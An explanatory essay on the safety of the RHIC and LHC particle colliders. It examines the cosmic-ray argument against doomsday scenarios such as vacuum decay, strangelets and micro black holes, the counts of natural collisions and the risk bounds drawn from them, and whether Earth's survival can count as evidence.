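# Particle Collider Safety and the Argument from Cosmic Rays

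## The colliders, the fears and the first answer

A particle collider accelerates two beams of subatomic particles in opposite directions and steers them into each other, so that physicists can study what flies out. Two of these machines are the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island, New York, and the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Before they opened, some people asked whether their collisions might start a process that would destroy the Earth. Physicists gave several answers. The best known, called the cosmic-ray argument, is that fast particles from space have made similar collisions for billions of years and the bodies they struck still exist, so collisions in the laboratory must be safe.

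Hardly any physicist believed in the danger. Kapusta (2008), in *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks*, wrote that he knew of no colleague who was really worried, and both colliders have since run for years without a disaster. But the cosmic-ray argument is harder to state correctly than it looks, and physicists were still fixing flaws in it in 2008, nine years after RHIC's critics first made them defend it in public.

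### What happens in a collision

Particle physicists measure energy in electron volts. A billion electron volts make 1 GeV, slightly more than the energy equivalent of a proton's mass, and a thousand GeV make 1 TeV. RHIC specialised in colliding heavy ions (large atomic nuclei), usually gold. Each gold nucleus has 197 protons and neutrons, and RHIC accelerated them to up to 100 GeV each. The collisions were meant to melt the nuclei into a quark-gluon plasma, in which the building blocks of protons and neutrons move freely, as they last did about a microsecond after the Big Bang. CERN designed the LHC mainly to collide single protons at 7 TeV per beam, though it also collides lead nuclei.

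Colliding two beams makes much more energy available for new particles than firing one beam at a stationary target. When a moving particle hits one at rest, momentum is conserved, so most of the energy goes into carrying the debris forward. The energy available for making new particles is the centre-of-mass energy, which is the energy in the frame where the total momentum is zero. For two equal beams that meet head-on, it is the sum of the two particles' energies, 14 TeV for the LHC's protons. For a proton of energy E that strikes a resting proton of mass m, it is roughly √(2Emc²), which grows only with the square root of E. To match the LHC, a proton hitting a stationary one needs about 10¹⁷ electron volts, or 100,000 TeV. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008), the report of CERN's LHC Safety Assessment Group (LSAG), gives this threshold. The equivalent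 for RHIC is about 20 TeV per proton or neutron.

Cosmic rays exceed both thresholds. They are particles, mostly protons with some heavier nuclei such as iron, that magnetic fields across the galaxy have accelerated. Detectors have recorded them at around 10²⁰ electron volts, a thousand times the LHC threshold. Centre-of-mass energy grows with the square root of the particle's energy, so these collisions reach about thirty times the LHC's centre-of-mass energy.

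None of this is much energy by everyday standards. Ellis and his co-authors compared an LHC proton collision to two mosquitoes flying into each other. Jaffe, Busza and colleagues made the standard comparison for RHIC in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, the 1999 safety review that Brookhaven's director commissioned. They pointed out that if total energy were what mattered, hitting a fastball would endanger the world more than any collision in an accelerator. A fastball carries about 100 joules, while two gold nuclei at RHIC carried about six millionths of a joule between them. But the ball spreads its energy over about 10²⁵ atoms, and the nuclei concentrate theirs in a region thousands of times smaller than an atom. Any exotic new process would need that concentration.

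Jaffe and colleagues argued that a better measure is the energy at which the smallest constituents, the quarks and gluons, hit each other. By that measure RHIC broke no record, because the Tevatron near Chicago and CERN's earlier electron-positron collider had already reached higher energies. What was new at RHIC was the size of the hot region and the number of quarks involved, hundreds at once in a central gold collision. Critics therefore had to identify a danger that depended on many quarks being together, since they could not simply call RHIC the most violent experiment ever.

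### Three feared outcomes

Vacuum decay is the most extreme of the fears. Physicists treat empty space as a medium that could exist in different phases, somewhat as water can be liquid or ice. The present phase might not be the one with the lowest energy. If so, a violent enough disturbance could in principle push a tiny region into a lower-energy phase, and the change would then spread at almost the speed of light and destroy everything it reached, including other galaxies. No known law requires space to be unstable in this way. Theory suggested that triggering the change would take far higher energy densities than RHIC's, but Jaffe and colleagues admitted that theory alone gave no compelling limit, and they relied on the cosmic-ray argument for this fear.

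Strangelets are hypothetical small lumps of matter made of up, down and strange quarks, whereas ordinary nuclei have only up and down quarks. In 1984 the theorist Edward Witten suggested that such matter might be more stable than ordinary nuclei. A positively charged strangelet would repel the nuclei around it and do no harm, but a negatively charged one would attract nuclei, absorb them and grow, if it lasted long enough. *The Black Hole Case* (Johnson 2009), a law professor's study of the controversy, quotes the astronomer Martin Rees's description of the result, an Earth turned into "an inert hyperdense sphere about one hundred metres across". This could happen only if strange matter were stable in bulk, very small lumps survived at least for a while, their stable charge were negative, and a collision could make one. The RHIC review judged each of these conditions unlikely.

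A collision could make a microscopic black hole only if gravity overwhelmed every other force, and ordinarily gravity is far too weak. The RHIC reviewers assumed the most favorable case, in which all the collision's energy is squeezed into the flattened volume of the nuclei, and still found gravity too weak by a factor of 10²². Under Einstein's theory, the LHC cannot make black holes either. The worry returned with the LHC because some newer theories add hidden dimensions of space, in which gravity could become strong at very short distances. Even if a black hole did form, it should vanish almost at once by losing mass through a predicted emission called Hawking radiation. Physicists broadly agree that Hawking radiation is real, but Ellis and colleagues conceded that no experiment had yet been sensitive enough to detect it directly.

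### Letters to a magazine

Kapusta traces the question back to the 1970s and the Bevalac, an accelerator at Berkeley. Two theorists, Tsung-Dao Lee and Gian-Carlo Wick, had proposed that squeezed nuclei might turn into a denser and possibly more stable form of matter, and at a conference in 1974 somebody asked what would happen if that matter could grow. In January 1978 a committee of seven, including Lee, spent a day and a half on the problem. Their one-page position paper, dated May 1979, gave two reasons not to worry. First, matter able to grow would have to be both extremely stable and electrically neutral, which was very unlikely. Second, if a laboratory could make it, cosmic rays striking the Moon should have made it too, but nothing of the kind had happened in billions of years. The laboratory upgraded the machine. The paper barely circulated, and when Kapusta later asked the director's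 office for a copy, a search found none.

The controversy over RHIC began in March 1999, when *Scientific American* ran "A Little Big Bang", Madhusree Mukerjee's feature about the plan to recreate matter from the early universe. The article alarmed some readers. Michael Cogill of British Columbia asked whether the experimenters might "somehow alter the underlying nature of things" beyond repair. Walter L. Wagner, who later sued over both colliders, asked about black holes.

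*Dangerous Ion Colliding Experiment?* (Smith, 1999) reproduced the July letters page, including Wagner's letter, on a physics mailing list. Wagner's calculations put RHIC below the energy needed for a black hole, but he allowed that they might be wrong and argued that nobody could find the true threshold without building the machine and trying it. If a hole did form and began to absorb matter before it exploded, he thought it would sink towards the centre of the Earth and consume the planet within minutes.

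Frank Wilczek, a theorist at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton who later won a Nobel Prize, replied in the same issue. He agreed that scientists had to take such questions seriously, and recalled that Enrico Fermi and others on the Manhattan Project had considered whether a nuclear explosion could set fire to the atmosphere. He then argued that cosmic rays hitting the atmosphere regularly cause more energetic nuclear collisions, so a disaster would already have occurred. He added that experiments under similar conditions had tested the theory well, and that he did not consider black holes at RHIC credible.

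He also mentioned a "speculative but quite respectable possibility" that RHIC would produce strangelets, and raised the idea of an "ice-9" transition, named after the fictional ice in Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle* that freezes any water it touches. He said this doomsday was not plausible either, because strangelets, if they existed at all, were "not aggressive" and would start out very small. The answer was candid but not very reassuring, since readers had asked about one way for the world to end and a leading physicist had added a second. Johnson thinks the strangelet controversy started with this apparent afterthought.

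Wilczek's one-sentence argument also had a scientific gap. Air is mostly nitrogen and oxygen, whose nuclei are much smaller than gold nuclei, so a cosmic ray hitting the atmosphere is not a very good copy of a gold collision. Wagner (1999), in *Rebuttal to Letter in Scientific American*, objected instead that reports of cosmic rays above the necessary energy, which he put at 4 million GeV, were exceedingly rare and had very wide error bars. He was wrong about cosmic rays in general, since the measured spectrum extends to energies some 25,000 times higher. His objection is stronger for very heavy nuclei. Jaffe and colleagues knew of no direct measurements of nuclei heavier than the iron and nickel group above 10 GeV per proton or neutron, and had to extrapolate from lower energies and lighter nuclei.

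On 18 July *The Sunday Times* of London ran the headline "Big Bang machine could destroy Earth". It quoted John Nelson, a physicist at the University of Birmingham, who called any risk astonishingly unlikely and added, "but I could not prove it". When Kapusta repeated the line in a 2005 after-dinner talk, a man in the audience said he was John Nelson and the paper had misquoted him. Brookhaven received emails, calls and letters from all over the world, according to Physics World's *Newspaper heightens collider fears*. Brookhaven National Laboratory (1999) reported in its staff bulletin that by mid-August family and friends were asking employees half-joking questions about the end of the world.

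Brookhaven's director, John Marburger, asked the physicists Wit Busza, Robert Jaffe, Jack Sandweiss and Wilczek to examine the scenarios. Wong wrote in *The Safety of Strangelets*, a later account in *Scientific American*, that Marburger acted after the wave of newspaper stories, but the *Sunday Times* article already mentioned the committee, so he must have acted before the worst of the coverage. The four physicists' review (BJSW) concluded that known physics "firmly excluded" a catastrophe. For strangelets, they applied the cosmic-ray argument to the Moon instead of Earth's atmosphere. The Moon has no atmosphere, and its surface contains iron for cosmic-ray iron to hit. Three theorists at CERN, Arnon Dar, Alvaro De Rújula and Ulrich Heinz (DDH), finished a separate paper on strangelets that August and also judged RHIC safe.

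Piet Hut and Martin Rees first used cosmic rays to test the stability of the vacuum in 1983, with the RHIC proposal in mind. Brookhaven began commissioning RHIC's rings on 24 June 1999, and Dunlop and Fischer (2026), in *The many lives of RHIC*, date the first gold collisions to 2000. A CERN study group concluded in 2003 that the LHC was safe, and LSAG confirmed and extended that conclusion in 2008. The LHC's first beams circulated in September 2008, and its first proton collisions followed in 2009. RHIC made its last collisions, between oxygen nuclei, on 6 February 2026 (Brookhaven National Laboratory, *A Smashing Success*, 2026). Its staff are now dismantling one of the two rings to make room for an electron-ion collider. CERN switched off the LHC on 29 June 2026 for a long rebuilding. The upgraded machine, due in 2030, should have up to ten times the luminosity of the original design,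 and therefore a far higher collision rate.

### The argument in five premises

Set out in full, the cosmic-ray argument runs as follows.

1. Cosmic rays make collisions with at least as much centre-of-mass energy as the collider's.
2. They have made far more of these collisions than the collider ever will.
3. Whatever those collisions produced would have behaved as the collider's products would.
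4. If the products had done harm, the harm would be visible.
5. Nobody sees any such harm.

Therefore the collider's collisions are safe.

The first two premises rest on measurement and are well supported, except for the extrapolation for very heavy nuclei. The fifth is hard to deny, because the Moon still exists. Most of the serious dispute concerns the third and fourth.

The problem with the third premise is that cosmic rays and colliders can produce particles moving at very different speeds. A cosmic ray strikes something at rest, so whatever it makes flies onward at nearly the speed of light. In a collider the momenta of the two beams cancel, so a heavy new particle may emerge slowly. A fast object might pass straight through the Earth or break up on the way, while a slow one would stay and have time to grow. Ellis and colleagues acknowledged in their introduction that the two cases "are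 not directly comparable" for this reason. The difference matters a great deal for strangelets and black holes, but not for vacuum decay, because a bubble of new vacuum would expand whether or not its source was moving.

The fourth premise looks safest when the disaster happens away from Earth. A Moon made of strange matter would be easy to notice, and a star converted by a strangelet would look something like a supernova. Vacuum decay poses a different problem because it would leave nobody to notice it. It is a real question whether people can count their own survival as evidence against such an event, and the early papers treated it only briefly.

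A failure in either premise would remove one reason for confidence without making a catastrophe more likely, as Jaffe and colleagues insisted. They did not treat the cosmic-ray evidence as central to the case on strangelets, which they thought basic physics could settle without it. This is a fair reply to anyone who mistakes a gap in the argument for evidence of danger. It is less reassuring to someone who doubts the theory, because the cosmic-ray argument's appeal was that it seemed to need so little theory.

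Even if all five premises are true, they don't prove that colliders are safe. Many trials without a disaster put an upper limit on the chance of disaster in the next one, and the true chance could be anywhere from zero up to that limit. Counting collisions can't settle how low the limit must be when everyone's life is at stake. The RHIC reviewers wrote that they would not try to decide what limit was acceptable, or weigh the probability of a catastrophe against its severity.

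## How many such collisions nature has made

The first two premises of the cosmic-ray argument concern the energy and number of collisions, and anyone with a calculator can check them. The energy comparison uses a quantity physicists call s, which is a system's total energy squared minus its total momentum squared times c². It is the same for every observer. In the frame where the total momentum is zero, only the energy term is left, so s equals the square of the centre-of-mass energy.

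When a cosmic-ray proton of energy E hits a proton at rest, the total energy is E + mc² and the squared momentum term, (pc)², is E² − m²c⁴. Subtracting this term from the square of the total energy gives s = 2Emc² + 2m²c⁴. At high energies the last term is negligible, so E ≈ s/(2mc²). For the LHC, s is (14,000 GeV)², or 1.96×10⁸ GeV², and 2mc² is 1.88 GeV. A cosmic-ray proton therefore needs about 10⁸ GeV, or 10¹⁷ eV, to match an LHC collision, which is roughly 15,000 times the energy of a proton in the LHC's beam.

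Cosmic rays need much less energy to produce such collisions if both particles are moving. *Astrophysical Neutrino Sources as Colliders* (2026) gives the example of two 100 TeV cosmic rays, which typically collide at 140 TeV, ten times the LHC's energy. A single cosmic ray would need about 10¹⁹ eV, 100,000 times the energy of each of those two, to reach the same collision energy by hitting a proton at rest. Collisions between cosmic rays are very rare in any one place, but they become important for vacuum decay, because collisions anywhere in the visible universe count.

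### Counting impacts

Cosmic rays of at least 10¹⁷ eV arrive at a rate of about 5×10⁻¹⁴ per square centimetre per second, or about one per square kilometre every half-hour. Ellis and colleagues multiplied this rate by the Earth's surface area (5×10¹⁸ square centimetres) and its age (4.5 billion years) and got over 3×10²² impacts. The LHC was designed to produce a billion proton collisions per second in each of its two main detectors for about ten million seconds a year, or about 10¹⁷ collisions per detector over the planned life of the experiments. Cosmic rays have therefore already caused roughly 100,000 times as many collisions on Earth as the LHC was planned to produce in both detectors.

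The LHC produces these collisions much faster than cosmic rays do on Earth. The whole planet receives about 250,000 such impacts per second, compared with a billion in a single detector, and the natural total is larger only because the bombardment has gone on for so long. The flux estimate appears reliable. *Triggering Higgs vacuum decay* (Strumia, 2023) gives a rough fit to measurements from the Pierre Auger Observatory in Argentina, and integrating that fit above 10¹⁷ eV yields the same 5×10⁻¹⁴.

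The Sun has about 10,000 times the Earth's surface area, so it has been through the equivalent of about a billion LHC programmes. Ellis and colleagues multiplied this by 10¹¹ stars in the galaxy and 10¹¹ galaxies in the visible universe to get 10³¹ programmes, with another 3×10¹³ every second. This multiplication assumes that cosmic rays are about as common elsewhere as they are here, which nobody has measured galaxy by galaxy. But even if the total were too high by a factor of a billion, it would still be 10²² programmes.

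The figure for the Earth may overstate the safety margin, because it is calculated as if every cosmic ray were a proton. An iron nucleus's energy is divided among 56 protons and neutrons, so it needs 56 times the energy for each of them to match an LHC proton. Particles that energetic are about 10,000 times rarer. According to Strumia, observatories have not yet determined what the highest-energy cosmic rays are made of, but their data suggest something between protons and heavier nuclei. In the extreme case that all of them were iron, the Earth's 100,000 programmes would shrink to ten or twenty, and the Sun's billion to about 100,000.

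### From a clean record to a risk bound

Suppose each collision has the same small chance q of causing a disaster. The chance that N collisions all pass safely is (1 − q)ᴺ, which is very close to e^(−qN). That chance is 37% if q is 1/N, 5% if q is 3/N, and less than one in 20,000 if q is 10/N. A clean record of N collisions is therefore unlikely if q is much above 1/N. A laboratory that makes n more collisions runs a total risk of about nq, which is at most about n/N, or 3n/N for 95% confidence.

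The result is an upper bound on the risk, not an estimate of it. It depends on the third and fourth premises, that natural and laboratory collisions are alike in the ways that matter and that a disaster would leave someone able to observe it.

The choice of N depends on the disaster. If a process would destroy the Earth but not the Sun, only impacts on the Earth or similar bodies count, and the Earth's survival limits the risk from the LHC's whole programme to about one in 100,000. That is not very reassuring when everyone could die. If the process would also destroy stars, the Sun's survival lowers the limit to one in a billion.

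### Vacuum decay and the past light cone

Vacuum decay allows the largest N. A bubble of lower-energy vacuum releases energy in proportion to its volume, while forming its wall takes energy in proportion to its surface area. If the bubble releases ε per unit volume and the wall takes σ per unit area, the two energies balance at a radius of 3σ/ε. A bubble can appear spontaneously at this radius, by quantum tunnelling, and keep growing, but much smaller bubbles collapse.

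The Soviet physicist Lev Okun helped to work this out in 1974. In *Spacetime and vacuum as seen from Moscow* he recalled that his back shivered when he first thought that a collider might set off such a bubble. He reassured himself that every possible collision had already happened in the early universe. A few months later he made this argument to Andrei Sakharov, who replied that such theoretical work should be forbidden, and then rejected the argument: "Nobody had collided two nuclei of lead." Sakharov had a point, because the early universe contained no heavy nuclei like lead, which form in and around stars.

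Hut and Rees gave a better answer in 1983 by counting cosmic-ray collisions. A bubble would expand at almost the speed of light, so any decay that started close enough and long enough ago would already have reached us. The region of space and time that meets this condition is our past light cone, and every collision inside it counts as a trial. The cosmic-ray argument is strongest for vacuum decay because the speed of the collision's products doesn't matter.

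Mack and McNees (2018), in *Bounds on extra dimensions from micro black holes*, rebuilt the count for the most energetic protons. Hut and Rees used a flux that puts the density of cosmic rays above 10²⁰ eV at around 10⁻²³ per cubic metre, or one in a cube some 50,000 kilometres across. They took the target area that each presents to the others to be 10⁻⁵² square metres. Squaring the density and multiplying by this area and the speed of light gives about 3×10⁻⁹⁰ collisions per cubic metre per second. The past light cone, taken as c³T⁴ with T equal to ten billion years, has a volume of about 3×10⁹⁵ cubic metre seconds. The product is about 8×10⁵ collisions, which Hut and Rees rounded down to 10⁵, at energies around 10⁸ TeV, or about seven million times the LHC's energy.

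With the Auger data the number drops to a few thousand, because the flux falls steeply above about 3×10¹⁹ eV, probably because faster protons lose energy to the faint microwave radiation that fills space. The calculation assumes that cosmic rays are spread evenly, but Strumia points out that they must be far denser where they are produced. Collisions increase with the square of the density, so this raises the total. His estimates of the increase range from a factor of a million, for acceleration regions the size of a galaxy, to a factor of 10⁵⁹, for newborn magnetars (neutron stars with extreme magnetic fields). The range is this wide mostly because nobody has identified the sources, but every candidate raises the count.

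### Iron, gold and lead

RHIC's collisions were less energetic than these but involved whole nuclei, so the relevant natural collisions are those between two iron nuclei with at least 100 GeV per proton or neutron on each side. Hut and Rees estimated that about 10⁴⁷ such collisions have occurred in our past light cone. Jaffe and colleagues expected about 2×10¹¹ gold collisions over RHIC's lifetime. If iron is a fair substitute for gold, dividing the second number by the first gives a bound of 2×10⁻³⁶ on the chance that RHIC would trigger vacuum decay.

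The bound is weaker if we count only collisions between nuclei as heavy as gold. Such nuclei are about 100,000 times rarer than iron in cosmic rays, and both colliding nuclei have to be that heavy, so the count falls by a factor of 10¹⁰ and the bound rises to 2×10⁻²⁶. Jaffe and colleagues' general formula contains a factor for the mass of the nucleus, which they left out of this last step. Including it raises the bound about thirtyfold, to about 6×10⁻²⁵, which makes no practical difference.

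The iron figure is based on measurements. Both nuclei are moving, so each needs only 100 GeV per proton or neutron, and experiments had measured cosmic-ray iron up to about 2,000. For gold, Jaffe and colleagues had to extrapolate from two patterns. Every kind of nucleus that experimenters had tracked to high energy became rarer with energy at about the same rate, and the proportions of the elements in cosmic rays matched those in the solar system, usually to within a factor of ten. Either pattern could fail somewhere, but if gold were a million times rarer than they assumed, the bound would weaken by a factor of a trillion and still be below one in a trillion.

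Sakharov's objection is harder to dismiss for the LHC, which does collide lead with lead, at about 2.8 TeV per proton or neutron. *Heavy-ion physics studies for the Future Circular Collider* (2014) gives the cosmic-ray equivalent as a few times 10¹⁶ eV, but this works out as the energy of each proton or neutron. A whole lead nucleus would need about 3.5×10¹⁸ eV to reproduce the collision by hitting lead at rest. Very few cosmic rays have that much energy, and hardly any of those are lead. If one in 100,000 of them were as heavy as lead, and so were one in 100,000 of the nuclei on the Moon's surface, about 10⁸ such collisions would have happened there in the Moon's history. That is about a thousandth of the number the LHC makes, so the second premise, taken literally for lead on lead, fails on the Moon.

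For lead nuclei at the LHC's energy, Jaffe and colleagues' formula gives about 3×10³⁰ natural collisions in our past light cone. Ellis and colleagues expected the LHC to make about as many heavy-ion collisions as RHIC, which bounds the risk of vacuum decay at roughly 6×10⁻²⁰. Okun allowed that the heaviest nuclei might be only 10⁻¹⁰ as abundant as iron, rather than 10⁻⁵, which weakens the bound to about one in two billion. The risk could be that high only if our vacuum can decay, lead collisions can trigger the decay but iron collisions cannot, and heavy nuclei are at the rarest end of Okun's range.

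### Can our vacuum decay?

An unstable vacuum was only speculation in 1999, but CERN's discovery of the Higgs boson in 2012 made the question more concrete. The Higgs field fills all of space and gives elementary particles their masses, and physicists can now calculate how its energy should change if the field became far stronger. Given the measured masses of the Higgs boson and the top quark (the heaviest known particle), the energy seems to rise at first, forming a barrier, and then fall below its present level. Space would then be metastable, meaning stable for now but not in its lowest energy state.

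Whether the vacuum is fully stable depends on the top quark's mass, which is very near the boundary. Baer and Barger (2026), in *Top-Quark Physics after Evidence for Toponium*, report that full stability requires a mass below 171.53 ± 0.42 GeV. The standard average, 172.4 ± 0.7 GeV, is about one standard deviation above that limit, though another determination is 2.6 standard deviations above it. They add that a metastable vacuum would have a lifetime much longer than the age of the universe.

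Other recent papers put the odds differently. *Constraining the real singlet extension of the Standard Model* (2026) concludes that the data cannot yet rule out stability. *Global analysis of a minimally extended scotogenic model* (2026) leans further towards metastability. It cites a calculation in which the same average mass of the top quark is 1.9 standard deviations too heavy for stability, and a more precise measurement is 5.1 too heavy. The second result is uncertain because the mass comes from matching collision data to a simulation. Baer and Barger warn that a mass obtained this way differs from the one in the stability calculation by 0.6 to 0.9 GeV, two or three times the quoted error. Metastability is probably the better guess, provided that no undiscovered particles change the calculation. That assumption has to hold over a very long extrapolation, from the LHC's energies to the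 Planck scale, where gravity becomes as strong as the other forces.

### Could a collision set it off?

A metastable vacuum is dangerous only if something can push it over the barrier. The instability would begin at field strengths of around 10¹⁰ GeV, nearly a million times the LHC's collision energy, but the main obstacle is getting the particles into the right arrangement. Strumia calculates that the smallest bubble able to grow contains about 1,000 Higgs particles, overlapping in a region billions of times smaller than a proton. Its total energy is only about 500 joules, the kinetic energy of five fastballs. The chance that two colliding particles turn into this orderly arrangement is suppressed by a factor of roughly e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰.

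Some physicists had suspected a loophole because, in the simplest calculations, the production of many Higgs particles grows explosively with their number. Strumia argues that those calculations break down just where the growth would become important, and that production is suppressed according to the first method that works in that range. He extends the bubble calculation to the Higgs field using simplified bubble shapes, so his result is not a full proof. But even on his most generous assumptions, there have been fewer than e¹⁶⁰ natural collisions near the required energy, far too few to offset a suppression of e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰.

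If Strumia is right, vacuum decay from two-particle collisions is so unlikely that the cosmic-ray record is hardly needed. He also finds that a thousand cosmic rays have never met at one point at these energies, and he speculates about futuristic machines that would focus enough particles together to start the decay on purpose. N would be zero for such a machine, so the cosmic-ray argument could not show that it was safe.

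A small black hole might also trigger vacuum decay. *Higgs boson cosmology* (2015) reports calculations in which tiny black holes seed bubbles, much as specks of dust seed raindrops, and cause the decay before they can evaporate. If space has hidden dimensions, the LHC might conceivably make such holes, which the paper calls "an alarming prospect". For reassurance it relies on cosmic rays, which would have made them too. For one version of gravity with a single extra dimension, Mack and McNees estimated that cosmic rays would have made about 10¹¹ black holes in our past light cone. Since the vacuum is still here, they concluded that gravity cannot work that way, provided that black holes do seed decay.

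Newer theory suggests that small black holes mostly don't trigger vacuum decay. *Vacuum Decay around Black Holes formed from Collapse* (2025) finds only a weak effect, with no strong enhancement for the smallest holes. In *Dissipative Losses In Black Hole-Induced Vacuum Decay* (2026), fast-moving bubbles lose so much energy to radiation that they slow down before the decay can run away. *False vacuum decay around black holes* (2026) notes that a black hole's radiation thins out rapidly with distance, and argues that black holes are most likely not sufficient triggers, including for the Higgs field. Parts of this work use simplified fields in place of the real one, so the question isn't settled. The answer hardly matters for collider safety, because if small black holes did trigger decay, the natural ones would have done so long ago.

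### A collider of 100 TeV

The Future Circular Collider is CERN's proposed successor to the LHC. Its proton version, FCC-hh, would run in a tunnel about 90 kilometres long. Early plans aimed for 100 TeV, but *Modelling electroweak interactions at lepton colliders* (2026) gives 80 to 90 TeV, with a dataset of 20 inverse attobarns (a measure of accumulated collisions) for each of two main detectors over 25 years. *Future 100 TeV colliders' safety* (Sokolov and Pshirkov, 2016) uses a proton cross-section of 100 millibarns. At that value, the dataset comes to about 2×10¹⁸ collisions per detector, twenty times the LHC's original plan.

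A cosmic ray needs about 4×10¹⁸ eV to match a 90 TeV collision, and such particles are nearly 2,000 times rarer than those at the LHC's threshold. The following totals use Ellis and colleagues' method, with Strumia's fit for the flux.

| Where cosmic rays have struck | LHC programmes completed | FCC-hh programmes completed |
|---|---|---|
| The Earth | 100,000 | about 5 |
| The Sun | 10⁹ | about 50,000 |
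| All stars in the visible universe | 10³¹ | about 5×10²⁶ |

The Earth's own history would no longer provide much evidence of safety. Cosmic rays striking the Earth would have carried out the equivalent of only five collider programmes, and five without a disaster still allow a risk of one in five for the next. Even that figure assumes that all the cosmic rays are protons. Iron nuclei would need more than 2×10²⁰ eV to count, which is about the highest energy anyone has recorded. The argument remains strong for vacuum decay, because collisions with stars alone limit the risk to about 2×10⁻²⁷. Head-on collisions between cosmic rays in space add to the total, and these need only 45 TeV per proton.

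Dangers that would stay on one planet need other evidence. Sokolov and Pshirkov studied one of these dangers, that a 100 TeV collider could make black holes that never evaporate. They found that if spacetime has more than six dimensions, such a black hole would take longer than the Solar System's lifetime to consume the Earth. With five or six dimensions, it could take as little as 100,000 to a million years. For those cases they used evidence from white dwarfs, the dense remnants of ordinary stars, which can stop some of the fast black holes that would pass through the Earth.

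## Whether our own survival counts as evidence

We could only ever have observed that the Earth survived, because if it had been destroyed, or a bubble of new vacuum had reached it, no one would be here to report it. Physicists defending the colliders nevertheless often cited survival as evidence of safety. Ellis and colleagues calculated that cosmic-ray collisions on Earth have amounted to 100,000 LHC programmes, "and the planet still exists". They ruled out vacuum decay by citing the "continued existence of the Universe". Jaffe and colleagues likewise took our existence as evidence that no such bubble has ever formed in our past light cone.

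Imagine two groups of a million Earth-like planets, all bombarded by cosmic rays for four billion years. In the first group, the rays rarely set off a planet-destroying disaster, and 999,000 planets survive. In the second, they nearly always do, and only 1,000 survive. Astronomers on every surviving planet would find no such disaster in its history, so the record would look the same in both groups. This is an observer selection effect, a distortion of evidence that arises because only survivors are there to observe.

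More planets survive in the first group than in the second, and the dispute is over whether an astronomer on a surviving planet may use that difference as evidence. If both groups existed, a survivor could be confident of belonging to the first. But the laws of physics are presumably the same everywhere, so only one of the groups can be real, and in a large enough universe some planets would survive whichever group that is.

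### Bodies we could outlive

The simplest remedy is to look at objects whose destruction would not have affected the Earth. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, noted that no planet from Mercury to Neptune has turned into a black hole or a lump of strange matter in 4.6 billion years. Astronomers have also seen planets around other stars block some of their star's light, which an imploded planet could not do. Many stars have survived for more than ten billion years.

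By this standard the Sun is no better than the Earth as evidence, because nobody here would have survived its destruction. Jupiter is better. It has about a hundred times the Earth's surface area, so cosmic rays have produced as many collisions there as some ten million LHC programmes would. Other stars are better still. White dwarfs, which matter most for assessing the risk from black holes, are also so far away that their destruction would not kill anyone on Earth.

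The Moon is a harder case. Jaffe and colleagues expected a growing strangelet to release energy as it absorbed nuclei, perhaps enough to vaporise the material around it. If it released a million electron volts for each proton and neutron, about a seventh of what the Sun gets from fusing hydrogen, converting the whole Moon would release as much energy as the Sun emits in nearly 600 years. The energy reaching the Earth would be about 100,000 times what it takes to boil away the oceans. If the Moon had been converted quickly at any time in the past few hundred million years, nobody would be here to observe that it was gone.

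Life on Earth could have survived a slow conversion of the Moon. Spread over the Moon's whole history, the same energy would add only about 2% to the sunlight reaching the Earth. A fast conversion early on might also have left time for life to start afterwards. The Moon's survival is therefore only partly free of the selection effect.

Evidence from distant stars, which Dar, De Rújula and Heinz used in their 1999 paper on strangelets, doesn't have this problem. Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, summarised their argument before looking for flaws in it. Strangelets able to destroy the Earth quickly should also set off supernova-like explosions in stars, and even strangelets that took hundreds of millions of years to destroy a planet would make stars noticeably brighter. We could safely observe either event in another galaxy.

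Tegmark and Bostrom identified a remaining loophole. The destruction of other bodies might be linked to our own, either by a common cause or because an imploding planet threw out strangelets or black holes that then destroyed the Earth. But if such a chain reaction spread more slowly than light, astronomers should see dark spheres growing in the sky. Only vacuum decay would go undetected by all these checks, because the bubble would reach us almost at the same time as the light that could have revealed it.

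### The Earth's late formation

Tegmark and Bostrom used the date when the Earth formed as evidence about vacuum decay. Suppose that bubbles destroy any region of space at random, after an average time τ. The chance that a region lasts a time t is then e^(−t/τ). The Earth formed about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If τ were a billion years, a region would be about sixty times more likely to last five billion years than 9.1 billion. Most observers would then live on planets that formed early, and a planet as young as ours would be surprising.

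To put numbers on this, they used an estimate of when habitable planets form, based on simulations that included the build-up of heavy elements, supernovae and gamma-ray bursts. They multiplied the formation rate at each date by e^(−t/τ) and calculated how many observers would find that their planet had formed as late as the Earth or later.

| Average time between catastrophes (τ) | Share of observers on planets as late as the Earth |
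|---|---|
| 2.5 billion years | 5% |
| 1.6 billion years | 1% |
| 1.1 billion years | 0.1% |

A shorter average time between catastrophes would make the Earth's late formation even less likely, so at 99.9% confidence such catastrophes happen no more than about once in a billion years in any one place. The calculation doesn't require knowing how long intelligent life takes to evolve, because at a constant catastrophe rate that wait reduces every planet's chance of survival by the same factor, which cancels out.

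Tegmark and Bostrom used the RHIC review's estimate that nature would trigger any such disaster at least 1,000 times as often as an accelerator would. Dividing one in a billion by 1,000 gives a collider risk of at most 10⁻¹² per year.

They assumed that the catastrophe rate is constant and that cosmic rays and matter are spread about evenly through space. They expected errors of around 10% from variation in the rate and in the density of matter, and around 20% from the model of planet formation. The argument also treats the Earth as a random draw from all planets with observers, and relies on that single draw. The astrophysicist Jordi Miralda-Escudé pointed out to them that a past light cone grows as the fourth power of time, so the chance of escaping every bubble falls more steeply than e^(−t/τ), which would tighten the bound.

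Kent criticized this reasoning in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*. If a danger can strike planets only after they form, and does so at a constant rate, a planet that formed late has the same chance of surviving its first 4.6 billion years as one that formed early, so its formation date provides no evidence about the danger. For example, an asteroid can't destroy a planet that hasn't formed yet, and a strangelet that arrived before the Solar System existed would probably not have remained in the area.

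This is right, but it doesn't affect the argument about vacuum decay, because a bubble would also prevent planets from forming later in the space it swept through. The extended version of Tegmark and Bostrom's paper relies on the Earth's formation date to bound the risk of vacuum decay, and on planets and stars to bound the other risks. It thanks Kent, among others, for spotting loopholes.

Kent also disputed the factor of 1,000, noting that on sufficiently conservative assumptions the RHIC review supported a factor of only ten. The difference matters for strangelets, but for vacuum decay Hut and Rees's count gives a vastly larger margin. The figure of 10⁻¹² is therefore not a good summary of the risk from any one danger, because it combines a catastrophe rate that applies to vacuum decay with a safety factor that is far too small for it.

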